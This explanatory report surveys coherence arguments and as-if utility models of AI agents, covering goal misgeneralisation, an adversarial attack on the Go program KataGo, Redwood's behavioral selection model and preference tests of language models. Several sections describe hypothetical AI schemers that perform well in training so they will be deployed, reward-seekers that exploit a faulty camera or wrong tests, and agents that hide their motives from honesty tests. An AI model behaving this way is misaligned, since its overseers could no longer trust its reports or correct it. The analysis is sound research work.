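Xu and Rivera do examine the internal activity of language models. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, on maths problems, with feedback either on every token (a word or a piece of one) of a text or on one random token. They treated the single-token version as the counterpart of a goal that rewards only a few states. A classifier trained on the models' internal activity could also tell the two versions apart, with some noise, after fine-tuning on a different set of maths problems. But the researchers trained the two versions differently, and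 the experiment doesn't establish that the single-token version is more goal-directed.

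## What would make an AI agent coherent

A capable AI might have incoherent preferences even if they can cost it money. Bales's second premise, Avoidance, is that advanced AI will not be open to this kind of exploitation. The argument for it is that people will work hard to make AI systems competent, keep only the best ones, and use AI to improve the next generation. An agent that pays three times to get back to where it started is not competent, so this work should remove the preferences that lead it to do so.

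*Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) describes three ways AI agents could become coherent. An agent might notice that its preferences conflict and repair them. Its makers, or the process that trains it, might select for coherence. Or coherent agents might outcompete incoherent ones. Nobody has to know the coherence theorems for this to happen, as long as incoherence puts an agent at a disadvantage and that disadvantage leads to a change.

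An agent can repair its preferences only if it can detect and edit them. Selection and competition depend only on what an agent does, so they could make it coherent even if it contains nothing like a utility function.

### An agent that repairs itself

Grace imagines a creature called Alex, which is like Shah's twitching robot. Alex counts as a maximiser by Shah's construction, but it twitches because it has several conflicting urges. If it can notice this and change itself, it will probably resolve the conflict and start to move differently. So looking coherent from outside does not guarantee that an agent will stay the same.

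A more realistic example is Assistant-Bot, which buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and later accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evening. The user now pays $6 a week for a membership worse than the $5 one. An observer could say that the bot wanted exactly this series of purchases, or that it likes talking to gym salespeople. But if it wants its user to have money and a good membership, and weighs the two differently from one offer to the next, it has a reason to change how it weighs them.

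Grace compares this to two cars parked in driveways, each with a couple inside. One couple is happy sitting there, while the other can't agree whether to drive to the mountains or the sea. Neither car is moving, but the second will probably drive off once the couple settles the argument.

AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), a page that Grace wrote for that research group, lists what an agent needs in order to repair itself:

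- It can detect the flaw, which may be hard if the flaw is a logical relation among all its preferences.
- The realistic chance of a loss is large enough for it to bother.
- The prospect of a loss makes it want to be coherent. It might instead conclude that losing the money is good, since it approved of every trade that led there.
- It is able to change its own preferences.

Today's language models could easily fail the last condition. Most can't change their own weights during use, so a model that detected that it was trading like Assistant-Bot could at most save a note for later use or alert its user.

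An agent that meets all four conditions still has to decide what to repair. The professor in Gustafsson's example could break her circle by reversing any one of her three preferences, and the money pump gives her no reason to pick one over the others.

Bales describes a case where an agent might not want to make the repair. Suppose an AI prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and is training its successor. It could make the successor coherent by having it prefer A to C. But the successor would then pay to get A instead of C, which the first AI would see as paying to make things worse. The first AI might accept this if someone were exploiting the circular preferences, but otherwise it has some reason to leave them unchanged.

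### What are the inner preferences?

This account assumes that Alex and Assistant-Bot have preferences distinct from their behaviour. The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that Grace never explains what these preferences are. In a footnote, she suggests that part of an agent's inner workings might count as a preference if it tends to produce actions that favour certain outcomes in a range of circumstances. Ngo thinks this still defines preferences by behaviour, which brings back Shah's problem. The comparison with parked cars doesn't help much here, because anyone can ask each passenger where they want to go, but a neural network doesn't come divided into separate parts that could be asked.

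Ngo compared expected utility to health points in a computer game, where a character dies when its points run out. People could prove theorems about health points in such games, and the idea is clearly related to real health, but it's unclear what a real person's health points would be. Another commenter replied that it would be a great advance to show that doctors deciding whom to treat first do best by tracking such a number. Ngo agreed that this could help doctors set priorities, and thought economists use utility in a similar way. But he wouldn't want anyone to design an artificial liver by maximizing its health points, because the number doesn't help explain how a liver works at the level of cells and tissues.

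If he is right, a utility function could be good enough to predict which trades an AI accepts but poor at predicting how the AI would change itself. Grace herself says that the result of a repair depends on what kind of thing the agent's preferences are and how the agent detects and resolves problems.

A coherent agent could in principle do anything, but Grace guesses that agents that become coherent will mostly want what they wanted before and waste less in getting it. Suppose an agent doesn't mind whether it trades a red ball for ten blue balls or fifteen. It might give fifteen blue balls for a red one and then trade it back for ten, losing five blue balls. Grace expects such an agent to end up valuing every red ball at, say, twelve blue ones. It could also become coherent by coming to want that exact series of trades, but she thinks this is much less likely. She thinks becoming coherent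 will generally make agents more goal-directed.

Shah replied that he hadn't been arguing against this. He agreed that if an agent cares about something reasonably simple, coherence arguments show what follows from that. He denied that an agent must care about something just because it is intelligent. He thought it questionable whether GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, cared about anything, and he could imagine superintelligent expert systems that cared about nothing.

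Grace and Shah ended up largely agreeing that coherence pressure can turn weak goals into strong ones, that it probably does nothing to an agent with no goals, and that nobody knows how strong it is in between. Grace points out that people still choose inconsistently in Allais's gambles after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution. She adds that this doesn't tell us much about AI, because computers have sometimes quickly learned to do things that took evolution that long.

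### Selecting for behaviour

Developers and competitors don't need to know what an agent's preferences are, or whether it has any. Suppose developers train a trading agent and penalise it whenever it pays to end up with what it already had. Training will change the agent until it stops doing this. It might acquire a consistent set of prices, a habit of refusing offers that resemble earlier ones, or a rule like Thornley's about options it has turned down. All of these avoid the penalty, so the penalty doesn't determine which one the agent acquires.

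A commenter on Grace's post noted that an agent might avoid one particular money pump with a simple trick, which would then weaken the pressure to become coherent more generally. An agent that trades only apples and oranges in training might still make circular trades with gym memberships. Selection can remove only losses that occur, and agents that behave alike in training can behave differently afterwards.

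Developers also want more than coherence. Grace imagines an agent that values red balls more highly on Tuesdays. The agent is coherent, because it can treat a Tuesday ball as a different product, so it has no reason to change itself. But if its owner has just refused to pay $13 for a red ball and the agent then buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday, the owner has a reason to change it. AI Impacts notes that in cases like this it's unclear whether coherence adds anything to the developers' wish for an agent that shares their preferences. If the developers' own preferences are inconsistent, an agent that matches them perfectly will be inconsistent too.

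Competition probably affects an even smaller part of an agent's behaviour. Grace expects it to favour coherence in how agents value the resources they need to survive. A trading system that keeps losing money on round trips will eventually run out, but circular preferences among fonts won't cause that problem unless someone finds a way to charge the system for switching.

### Does effective planning always look like utility?

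Yudkowsky thinks that training an agent on hard enough problems will produce something more general than a collection of such fixes. When he and Ngo discussed this in written conversations in September 2021, he said that people who think they can avoid the problem by not building an explicit maximiser are like an inventor who says his engine needn't obey the laws of thermodynamics because it isn't the idealised engine from the physics textbook.

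One of his examples is a cat, which catches mice in many different surroundings. He grants that the cat may have no obvious planning module. When it misses a mouse, small adjustments may take place all over its brain and change how it acts the next time. The adjusted patterns all help it catch mice because success and failure at catching mice shaped them. Someone who checked the brain neuron by neuron might therefore find no planner, although the cat as a whole steers towards the mouse.

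Yudkowsky describes coherence similarly. Suppose an agent trades five apples for something on Monday, trades that for two oranges on Tuesday, and then trades the oranges for four apples. It has lost an apple. If training removes such losses, the agent's separate decisions become more consistent with each other. Yudkowsky calls the result an imperfect shadow of a higher structure, utility. He compares this to a person doing arithmetic, whose conclusions are true of all numbers even though the person never checks them against every number.

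Ngo asked why a system couldn't make plans without being "consequentialist" about which plans it puts out, that is, choosing them for their results. Yudkowsky replied, "You're asking for nonwet water!" In his view, a plan that achieves something difficult has to steer events towards that result, whatever kind of system produced the plan. Ngo still saw a difference between a system that works out what would achieve a goal in a hypothetical situation and one that chooses what to say to achieve its own goals. Yudkowsky accepted that the first might be somewhat safer if anyone could build it, but he said it would become the dangerous kind as soon as someone gave it the real world as its hypothetical situation.

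The two systems could give the same answers to many planning questions, but only the second has a reason to shape its answers to influence the person reading them. An observer who knew only that a system produces effective plans could not tell which of the two it was, and so could not predict whether it would try to influence its reader.

Yudkowsky's view gives a reason to expect an as-if description to hold in new situations. He said that the human brain is large but its coherence is simple, and that simple patterns can carry over to very different circumstances. Ngo thought that people pursue goals successfully in new environments only because they can reflect on what they are doing, or because the new environments strongly resemble the old ones.

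Ngo and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what would count as evidence. When they continued their discussion later that month, Ngo asked which successful predictions people had made with expected utility theory. Yudkowsky pointed to the Apollo programme, because humans went to the moon even though evolution had shaped them to survive on the savannah. He also said the theory predicts that people want some things more than others, consider some things more likely than others, and combine the two when they choose. It also predicts that if a regulation stops someone from making money in one way, they will look for another.

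Ngo answered that we knew all this already. It is easy to overestimate how well an elegant theory fits known facts, and he thinks testing new predictions is almost the only reliable protection against this. Yudkowsky thought this standard would lead people to reject good theories. His example was evolutionary psychology's prediction that people will enjoy orgasms, which critics dismiss as too obvious, although he says no other theory of the mind specifically makes it. He added that natural selection and humans are the only two major examples of general optimisers, so a theory of general optimisers can hardly avoid relying on facts we already have. Ngo replied that people have also derived new predictions from evolutionary theory, and that if Yudkowsky's theory is as deep as he claims, it should have produced some too.

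Yudkowsky's one advance prediction was that a large neural network trained until it can solve many new kinds of problems will tend to value outcomes to different degrees, treat some possibilities as more likely than others, and roughly multiply value by likelihood when it divides limited resources between competing plans.

Suppose an AI has time to try only one of two repairs. One has a 50% chance of recovering 10 files, and the other has a 20% chance of recovering 30. If all the files are equally valuable, the first repair is worth 5 files on average and the second is worth 6, so the AI should choose the second. If the second repair's chance drops to 15%, it is worth only 4.5 files, and the AI should switch. An AI that always picks the more likely success would choose the first repair both times. Ngo had asked for predictions that had already succeeded. The prediction that the AI will switch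 had not, but it could be proved wrong. Researchers have since begun to measure whether more capable models choose more coherently.

### Is it worth being immune?

Bales doubts that selection will go as far as Avoidance requires, because immunity to money pumps may not be worth achieving. An agent loses nothing from a money pump that nobody runs. Someone could exploit an AI's circular preferences among three rare minerals only if they knew about the preferences, wanted to exploit them, and had access to the minerals.

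People who take advantage of others also rarely use money pumps. Fraudsters lie, powerful employers impose bad terms, investors profit from knowing more about the market, and countries threaten military force. An agent that satisfies all the axioms is still vulnerable to all of these. So developers who want their AI to lose less money may do better to teach it about the stock market than to check its preferences for cycles. Exact coherence also requires computing power, often an impossible amount.

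Greater intelligence might make coherence harder to achieve. Bales cites a claim that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than people do. A more intelligent agent notices more distinctions and can have preferences about all of them, so it has more ways to be inconsistent.

He also points out that many company boards decide by majority vote, although this can produce circular preferences. Suppose three directors are choosing a city for their office:

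| Director | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Prague | Lyon | Milan |
| Bob | Lyon | Milan | Prague |
| Carol | Milan | Prague | Lyon |

Alice and Bob prefer Lyon to Milan, Bob and Carol prefer Milan to Prague, and Carol and Alice prefer Prague to Lyon. Each director has a consistent ranking, but the board does not. If its office is in Milan and a landlord charges €1,000 per move, the board might vote to move to Lyon, then to Prague, and then back to Milan. It would have spent €3,000 to end up where it started, and all three directors would rather have kept the money.

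Companies face fierce competition, yet majority voting survives. Bales concludes that this weakness must either do little harm or bring benefits that outweigh the harm. He considers this suggestive at best, and other explanations are possible. Directors may rarely disagree in this pattern, and a rule against reopening settled questions would prevent the three moves without changing anyone's preferences.

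With such a rule, the result depends on the order of the votes. If the board first compares Lyon with Milan, and then the winner with Prague, it chooses Prague. If it starts with Milan and Prague, it chooses Lyon, and if it starts with Prague and Lyon, it chooses Milan. No single ranking of the cities predicts all three results. But someone who knows the voting rule, each director's ranking and the order of the votes can predict all three, assuming that the directors vote for the city they prefer each time.

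Bales may underestimate the benefits of coherence, because an incoherent agent can waste resources even if nobody exploits it. Grace imagines a company that cycles through three chief executives with different priorities. One week it tries to expand into textiles, and the next it tries to cut everything outside its main business. The company loses money even if none of the executives schemes against the others. An AI that works on one project for months could undo its own work in the same way, and its developers would have a reason to fix that.

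Such fixes might remain local. In *Contra “Strong Coherence”*, a post its author calls low-confidence speculation, DragonGod (2023) asks why animals and large neural networks have not become strict maximisers, and which environments would select for coherence. One commenter expects agents to resolve the explicit conflicts among the things they care about most, but doubts that they would want to become maximisers in every situation, since this would go against their existing preferences. Another points out that such agents could still build a maximiser on purpose, for example by putting an AI in a loop that scores plans and picks the best. We could then expect a utility function because somebody had written it in, without needing an argument about selection.

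Bales accepts only a weaker version of Avoidance. He thinks the risk of exploitation will push advanced AI towards approximate coherence, mainly in situations it is likely to meet, and especially where exploitation is a serious risk. An AI that negotiates with suppliers every day might become very consistent about prices and delivery dates but stay inconsistent about things it rarely has to decide. An AI might also avoid only the money pumps that humans can run. People who test it with bad trades could then find none that it accepts, although another AI might find one.

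## Agents that behave alike in training and differ afterwards

A utility model can fit everything an agent has done so far and still fail when conditions change. Economists saw this kind of failure with the Phillips curve. In the 1950s and 1960s, unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, and many economists concluded that a government could raise employment by accepting more inflation.

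Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), used a small model to show what was wrong with this. Suppose a baker expects all prices to rise by 2% this year, and the price of bread rises by 4%. She can't tell whether people want more bread or whether money is losing value faster than she thought. She assumes that it is partly the first, so she bakes more. If every producer reasons like this, then

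output above trend = *k* × (actual inflation − expected inflation)

Let *k* be 0.5. As long as people expect 2% inflation, a year with 4% inflation brings output 1% above trend, and an economist who plots output against inflation over many years with that expectation will find a stable curve. Now suppose the government raises inflation to 6% permanently. According to the curve, output should be 2% above trend, but once people expect 6%, actual and expected inflation are equal and output returns to trend.

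Lucas makes the same argument about forecasting models in general. Their equations summarise how people decide, and people decide differently when they expect a different policy. The resulting errors can be large. Earlier economists had estimated how much firms would invest in response to a tax credit for new equipment, assuming that firms expected the credit to last. Lucas calculates that a credit that is typically absent for five years and then available for one would have roughly 4.5 times the effect, though probably somewhat less if firms take time to adjust.

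He didn't dispute that the big forecasting models worked well over short periods. Forecasters kept adjusting their equations to match recent errors, and people usually change how they decide only slowly. But he argued that this success was no evidence about the effects of a new policy. Refitting the shop formula after every model update has the same limit.

### Looking under the hood

Friedman had already criticised the Phillips curve in 1968, by arguing that workers would eventually notice the higher prices and demand higher wages. Picchio, in *When the “Realism of Assumptions” Mattered*, points out how badly this fits Friedman's own rule that only a theory's predictions count. The curve was predicting well at the time. A defender could have told Friedman that it simply assumes fixed expectations, and that by his own standards it doesn't matter whether this assumption is realistic. Friedman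 looked at expectations anyway, and predicted that the trade-off would not last. In the recession of 1973–75, inflation and unemployment rose together. (Some historians dispute this version of events, but economists still treat it as a model of good work.)

The philosopher Daniel Hausman argues against Friedman's rule in *Why Look Under the Hood?* (1992). Someone buying a used car wants it to drive safely, cheaply and comfortably. Looking under the hood is useful even after a test drive, because the test drive can't show how the car will run over the next ten winters. Similarly, we use theories when we don't yet know whether their predictions are right, so we have reason to examine their assumptions. We would have no such reason if we could check every prediction a theory makes about its subject. In a passage quoted in *Economic Methodology Meets Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020), Hausman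 adds that assumptions matter most when someone extends a theory to new circumstances or revises it after a failure.

That blog post compares this with choosing between a polynomial and a decision tree that fit the same data equally well. Beyond the range of the data, the polynomial's predictions can grow without limit, while the tree keeps predicting the last value it learned. Anyone who knows how the two models work can predict this difference without collecting more data.

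Friedman's defenders can reply that it is unfair to judge a model outside its stated domain. The way a feather falls doesn't refute a formula that physicists recommend only for heavy balls. According to Picchio, the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defend standard economics similarly, arguing that evidence from neuroscience can't refute economic models because these models don't describe the brain.

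This reply seems right about what refutes a model, but it doesn't help a forecaster much. The forecaster has to know whether the next case belongs to the domain, and past data may not be enough to tell. If expected inflation has been 2% for twenty years, the forecaster can't tell from the figures that the curve depends on it. The forecaster can vary the conditions and see what happens, as people did with feathers. When that is too slow or too dangerous, the forecaster has to know something about what produces the pattern.

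### Three agents that restock a shelf

Suppose a pharmacy trains an AI agent to keep a medicine in stock. Each evening the agent reads the stock list and its messages, and can order boxes from supplier A or B. The next morning a camera counts the boxes on the shelf. The agent gets a reward of 1 if the camera counts at least 20. Each order from A subtracts 0.1 from its reward, and each order from B subtracts 0.2.

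In all 1,000 training cases, both suppliers deliver overnight and the camera counts correctly. The best policy is therefore to order any missing boxes from A. Three very different agents could learn to do exactly this:

- A planner wants at least 20 boxes on the shelf and works out the cheapest way to get them there.
- A set of habits links each number of missing boxes to an order, such as "three missing, order three from A".
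- A reward-seeker wants a high reward and works out what will make the camera count 20.

One as-if model fits all three without error. It gives a stocked shelf a utility of 1 and subtracts the cost of the order. Now suppose three boxes are missing, and the agent receives messages about a strike at supplier A, a camera stuck on 20, or both.

| Situation | As-if model's forecast | Planner | Habits | Reward-seeker |
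|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | Order from A | Orders from A | Orders from A | Orders from A |
| Strike at A | Order from B | Orders from B | Orders from A | Orders from B |
| Camera stuck on 20 | Order from A | Orders from A | Orders from A | Orders nothing |
| Both | Order from B | Orders from B | Orders from A | Orders nothing |

During the strike, an order from B is worth 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 to the planner, while an order from A is worth −0.1 because it achieves nothing. The reward-seeker makes the same calculation, so only the habit-driven agent acts differently. When the camera is stuck, only the reward-seeker acts differently, because it gets 1 for doing nothing and 0.9 for ordering from A. If the strike and the camera fault happen on the same evening, each of the three agents does something different.

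The as-if model always predicts the planner correctly, but it mispredicts the habits whenever there is a strike and the reward-seeker whenever the camera is stuck. An observer could instead have chosen a model that assigns utility to the camera's count. That model always predicts the reward-seeker correctly but mispredicts the planner when the camera is stuck. Both models fit the training cases equally well, so watching more ordinary evenings wouldn't help the observer choose between them.

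The pharmacy could include strikes in the training. The agent with habits would then lose reward until training changed it. Training might turn it into a planner, or might only add the habit "if A is on strike, order from B". With that added habit, the agent would pass every test with a strike but might still fail if both suppliers closed and the boxes had to come from another branch.

### A coin at the end of the level

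*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this kind of split in real systems. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, and training strengthens the ones that lead to reward. The researchers used CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts on the left and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The only reward is 10, for reaching the coin. The computer-generated training levels varied widely, but the coin was always at the right-hand end.

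The trained agent played well. The researchers then put the coin in random places, and the agent generally ignored it and went to the end of the level. It still avoided the obstacles, so it had kept its skills but used them to get to the wrong place. A utility model that rewards getting the coin fits the agent's behaviour in training but not in this test, whereas one that rewards moving right fits both.

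Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. They define it using Orseau and colleagues' comparison between agents and devices. The system must get a low reward in the new conditions, while its behaviour there is still more probable if it is pursuing some goal than if it is a device. This requires training varied enough for the system to acquire general skills, and another goal that is correlated with the reward in training but not afterwards. They expect systems to learn such a substitute when it is simpler than the intended goal or gives more frequent feedback.

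They found the same pattern in three other games:

- A mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When the researchers moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner.
- Another mouse learned to reach a yellow line. When it had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials.
- A third agent got a reward for opening chests, each of which used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agent usually collected all the keys before it opened the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

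The second mouse did not clearly make a mistake, because nobody could have worked out from its training reward alone whether the colour or the shape mattered. To predict its behaviour, a forecaster would have needed to know which of the two the network had learned to respond to.

More varied training helped with the coin. When just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agent went after the coin much more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level could find coins anywhere. But the first mouse kept relying on the corner until its training placed the cheese across quite a large region, so a small amount of variety doesn't always solve the problem.

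*CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent came to pursue the coin after it continued to learn in the levels with moved coins, without any information about rewards there. This remedy and more varied training both require the developers to know, or at least suspect, which conditions will change.

The experiments also show how hard it can be to identify the goal an agent has learned. "Go right" explains the CoinRun results, but so does "go to the tall wall at the end of the level". Langosco and colleagues needed further experiments to confirm the first explanation. They also found that the actor, the part of the agent that chooses moves, had learned to go in a certain direction, while the critic, the part that estimates how much reward is coming, had learned to value a certain place. Someone who inspected only the critic could have misjudged where the agent would go.

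### The Go program that could not see a ring

Agents can also fail in new conditions even when observers have identified their goal correctly. KataGo, an open-source program, plays the board game Go far better than any human. It uses a neural network to estimate its chance of winning and searches through possible moves to find the best one. Anyone who assumed that it maximises its chance of winning would nearly always have predicted the results of its games correctly.

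In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary to beat the Go program KataGo. The adversary learned by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo, rather than against itself as Go programs normally do, and could use KataGo's network to predict its replies. The adversary won more than 97% of its games, even when KataGo searched enough to play at a superhuman level.

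The opponent won with a trick rather than by playing Go well. A player captures a group of stones by filling all the empty points next to it. The opponent let KataGo form a ring around some of the opponent's stones, then gradually surrounded the ring. KataGo reacted to the danger only when it was too late to save its stones. The trick also worked against other superhuman Go programs, and strong human players could learn it and beat KataGo without help from a computer.

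KataGo was still trying to win, and one can still describe it as a maximiser that falsely believed its ring was safe, but this is the kind of belief that an observer adds after the defeat. Before 2022, an observer who assumed that KataGo had reasonable beliefs and wanted to win would have predicted that it would easily beat such an opponent. To predict the defeat, the observer would have needed to know that KataGo misjudges rings, and knowing that it really does estimate and compare winning chances wouldn't have helped.

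This weakness has been hard to remove. Wang and colleagues found that it persisted in versions of KataGo that had trained against the attack. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences, including a different type of network, and newly trained opponents beat all of them. KataGo's record against ordinary opponents did not reveal the weakness, because those opponents hardly ever tried to build such positions.

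### Which motivations does training select?

The pharmacy might want to know in advance which of the three agents its training is likely to produce. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, which the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published in December 2025, approaches such questions from the principle that training strengthens whatever computations inside an AI lead to rewarded behaviour. We should therefore expect an AI to contain computations that cause their own selection.

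To apply this, one draws a diagram of what the AI's actions can cause, including high reward and influence after training. One then imagines an AI that wants some particular thing in the diagram, and asks how much its behaviour would increase its own chance of being selected. In the post's example, a coding agent gets a reward for the tests its program passes, plus a score from another model that rates its work. Three kinds of motivation would do as well as possible:

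- Fitness-seekers want influence after training, or something that directly leads to it, such as reward.
- Schemers want something that they can get only later, and they need influence to get it. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible in the distant future would try to score well now so that people deploy it.
- Kludges are collections of narrower drives, such as passing tests and pleasing the rating model, that together happen to produce the highest reward.

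All of these lead to the same behaviour in training, so the reward can't favour one over another. In the pharmacy example, the agent that seeks reward is a fitness-seeker, and the agent that follows a set of habits is a simple kludge. A scheming agent could order exactly the same boxes so that it would be kept in use until it had a chance to get what it wanted.

An agent with the goal its developers intended may score slightly lower in training than an agent with a different goal. Suppose 2 of 100 tests are faulty and accept only a wrong answer. An agent whose goal is to write correct programs passes 98 tests, while one whose goal is to pass tests passes all 100. Training then favours the second agent, however clearly the developers explained what they wanted.

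The post allows that training may not produce any of the three optimal kinds. Many current models finish training without discovering every way to cheat, and still behave much as they did after learning to imitate text. The post also says schemers may be more likely because many possible long-term goals would make an AI a schemer. But a schemer has to work out how each task serves its distant goal, so training that favours quick decisions may count against it. The post compares these considerations to Bayesian reasoning, in which a hypothesis can fit the evidence perfectly and still be improbable because it was improbable to begin with.

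The post uses "motivation" to mean only a model of how the AI's inputs lead to its outputs. It doesn't claim that anything inside the AI is shaped like a motivation, and it concedes in a footnote that the definition can describe any behaviour, much as Shah's construction can. In this report's terms, the three kinds of motivation are therefore as-if models that predict the same behaviour in training but different behaviour afterwards.

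### What would separate them

Developers could try what the post calls an honest test, in which they make the AI a believable offer of high reward for doing something harmful or useless. A reward-seeker accepts, even if it knows that the developers will then train this tendency out of it. An AI that wants influence after training refuses, because accepting could make it lose that influence.

An acceptance would therefore be quite informative, but a refusal would be much less so, because it could come from either a schemer, which wants influence, or an AI with the motivations the developers intended. If developers keep the models that refuse, they select against reward-seekers and possibly in favour of the AIs that are best at hiding what they want.

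New tasks could help to identify a kludge. A fitness-seeker that knows which actions will get a reward in an unfamiliar task takes them immediately, whereas a kludge with the same knowledge may have no drive that applies and do badly until further training gives it one. Schemers may be the hardest to identify, because they have a reason to behave differently only when they think they have a real opportunity. According to the post, they might mistake a test for such an opportunity or be unable to tell the two apart.

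Developers can also examine an AI's internal computations. An AI can choose what it does in a test, but it probably has much less control over its intermediate computations. According to the post, this could make internal evidence harder to fake, although the methods for reading it may be unreliable. *From personas to intentions towards a science of motivations* warns that training could improve test results without changing the underlying motivations, so better results alone might be misleading.

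*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up from May 2026, applies the distinction to AI systems that cheat to get a higher score. Two such systems may have cheated equally often so far, but for different reasons. If a system cheats because it wants reward, a more capable system with the same motivation may find new and more dangerous ways to get it. If it cheats because of a few drives that suited its training, it is unlikely to pursue completely new strategies competently.

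The follow-up also concedes that the original model omits an important possibility, which is that an AI might reflect on what it wants and change its mind. Such reflection could be the main influence on its motivations. AI systems might also acquire motivations after training, for example from notes they leave for one another. Knowing exactly what training selected would then not be enough to predict their later behaviour.

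### How much of the mechanism is enough?

To predict all four rows of the table, an observer only needs to know whether news about suppliers affects the pharmacy agent's orders, and whether the agent cares about the shelf or the camera. The observer doesn't need to know whether the agent is a neural network or an ordinary program, or how it stores the number of missing boxes.

Lucas proposes a similarly limited remedy for economics. He wants forecasters to model how people's decisions depend on the policy they expect, but doesn't ask them to study the brain. He thinks this can work only if people understand the policy. If a government changes policy without any announced pattern, forecasters can't know what people expect, so they can't predict how people will respond. Picchio similarly thinks that data about psychology and the brain may help to show when an economic model will fail, but he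 doesn't conclude that neuroscience should replace economics.

Knowing an agent's goal and inputs is probably enough to predict what it does when it plans well and the new situation only changes which act serves its goal, as the strike does for the planner. If the agent is a set of habits, the observer needs something closer to the full list of them, because one habit reveals little about the others. An observer could know KataGo's goal and see everything it sees, and still be wrong about who would win, because the flaw was in how KataGo evaluated the board.

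Wang and colleagues found that flaw by training a program to search for ways to beat KataGo and then looking at how it won, rather than by working out how KataGo's network functions. Anyone who knows about the rings can now predict a class of KataGo's defeats without knowing much else about its network, but before the search nobody knew that the rings were what they needed to know about.

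## What tests of coherence in language models show

Unlike KataGo, language models have no single obvious aim. They write code, poems and tax advice, so researchers who model one as a maximiser have to estimate its utilities from its choices.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested the coherence of preferences in 23 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" or "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and asked each model which of two it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question 20 times, ten in each order. Of the 124,750 possible pairs, they used only about 9,000, mostly pairs whose two outcomes seemed close in utility.

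They then fitted a random-utility model, in which the utility of an outcome varies from one answer to the next. Each outcome *x* has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the chance that the model picks *x* over *y* is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose a model picks a horse over a kayak 84% of the time, and a kayak over a coffee mug 84% of the time. If all three variances are equal, the formula predicts that it will pick the horse over the mug about 98% of the time. No choice of variances brings this below 84%, so a model that usually preferred the mug to the horse would not fit.

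Mazeika and colleagues report that utilities fitted to GPT-4o's choices predicted 92.0% of its choices on pairs held back from the fitting, compared with 50.3% for a program that answered at random. The fit was generally better for models that scored higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge (the correlation was 0.76). Larger models also had fewer circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. These appeared in less than 1% of triples for the largest models, compared with the 25% expected if a coin flip decided every pair.

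Unlike Shah's copied policy, these utilities could have failed to predict the models' choices, because a ranking of 500 outcomes takes only about 3,800 bits to write down and determines all 124,750 choices between pairs of them. But the held-out questions had the same form as the others, so the test shows only how well the utilities predict new choices in familiar conditions.

Newer models also pass this test. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, the 2026 study with the 94.4% average, covered seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. Accuracies ranged from 88.9% to 100%, although each fit covered only one kind of outcome, such as countries or animal species. The trend may continue in the strongest models of autumn 2026, which are newer than any of these, but that is only a guess.

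### Gambles, paintings and hidden scores

A coherent ranking of outcomes is weak evidence for expected utility theory, because most of the axioms concern lotteries. Mazeika and colleagues therefore added lotteries to the list of outcomes, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. They fitted a utility to each lottery from the model's choices and compared it with the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its prizes. The gap was smaller for models with higher MMLU scores (correlation −0.87). When the models had to estimate the odds themselves, such as each candidate's chance of winning an election, the correlation was −0.68.

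This test is demanding in that it infers the distances between utilities from how consistently a model picks one sure thing over another. For the two umbrella walkers, those distances came from how they handled risk, and the two methods need not agree. A model could therefore satisfy all four axioms and still do badly on the test. If it always takes $100 over $50 and always takes $50 over nothing, its choices among sure things don't show where the utility of $50 lies between the other two.

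The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire at a particular museum. The largest models named the painting with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This is a modest test of forecasting under changed conditions, since the model has to write its own answer instead of choosing a letter, but the choice is still hypothetical.

In one experiment, they trained simple classifiers to read an outcome's utility from a model's internal activity while it processed that outcome alone. The classifiers' accuracy was close to chance for Llama 3.2 1B, but for Llama 3.3 70B it nearly matched that of utilities fitted directly to the model's choices. So the larger model's internal activity contains information about how much it will favour an outcome even before it has seen the alternative.

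That makes it more plausible that the network scores outcomes and compares the scores. But a classifier can find information that the network never uses. The chess experiments provide stronger evidence, because the network's confidence in the winning move dropped when researchers altered its activity. Even if the network uses these scores, it might not multiply them by probabilities.

### What an "A" can mean

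When GPT-4o has to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answers "A" whichever is listed first. Mazeika and colleagues think this is how it expresses indifference, since in both orders it chooses the money if the sum is raised to $10,000 and the car if it is lowered to $1,000. Averaging over the two orders turns such answers into a 50–50 split, which makes the utilities fit the other choices much better.

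Their explanation is plausible, but the example doesn't rule out a Thornley-style preferential gap, since a large enough improvement would presumably settle the choice even if there were a gap. To distinguish a gap from indifference, one would have to add a few dollars to the $3,000 instead of adding $7,000. The formula doesn't help much in telling them apart, because it can represent a gap as a utility that varies a lot.

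Whether to average out the effect of position also depends on the purpose. Position obscures what GPT-4o values, but its effect is one of the most useful things to know for a seller whose product is in the bottom row of a web shop. That is why the shop formula gives position a weight.

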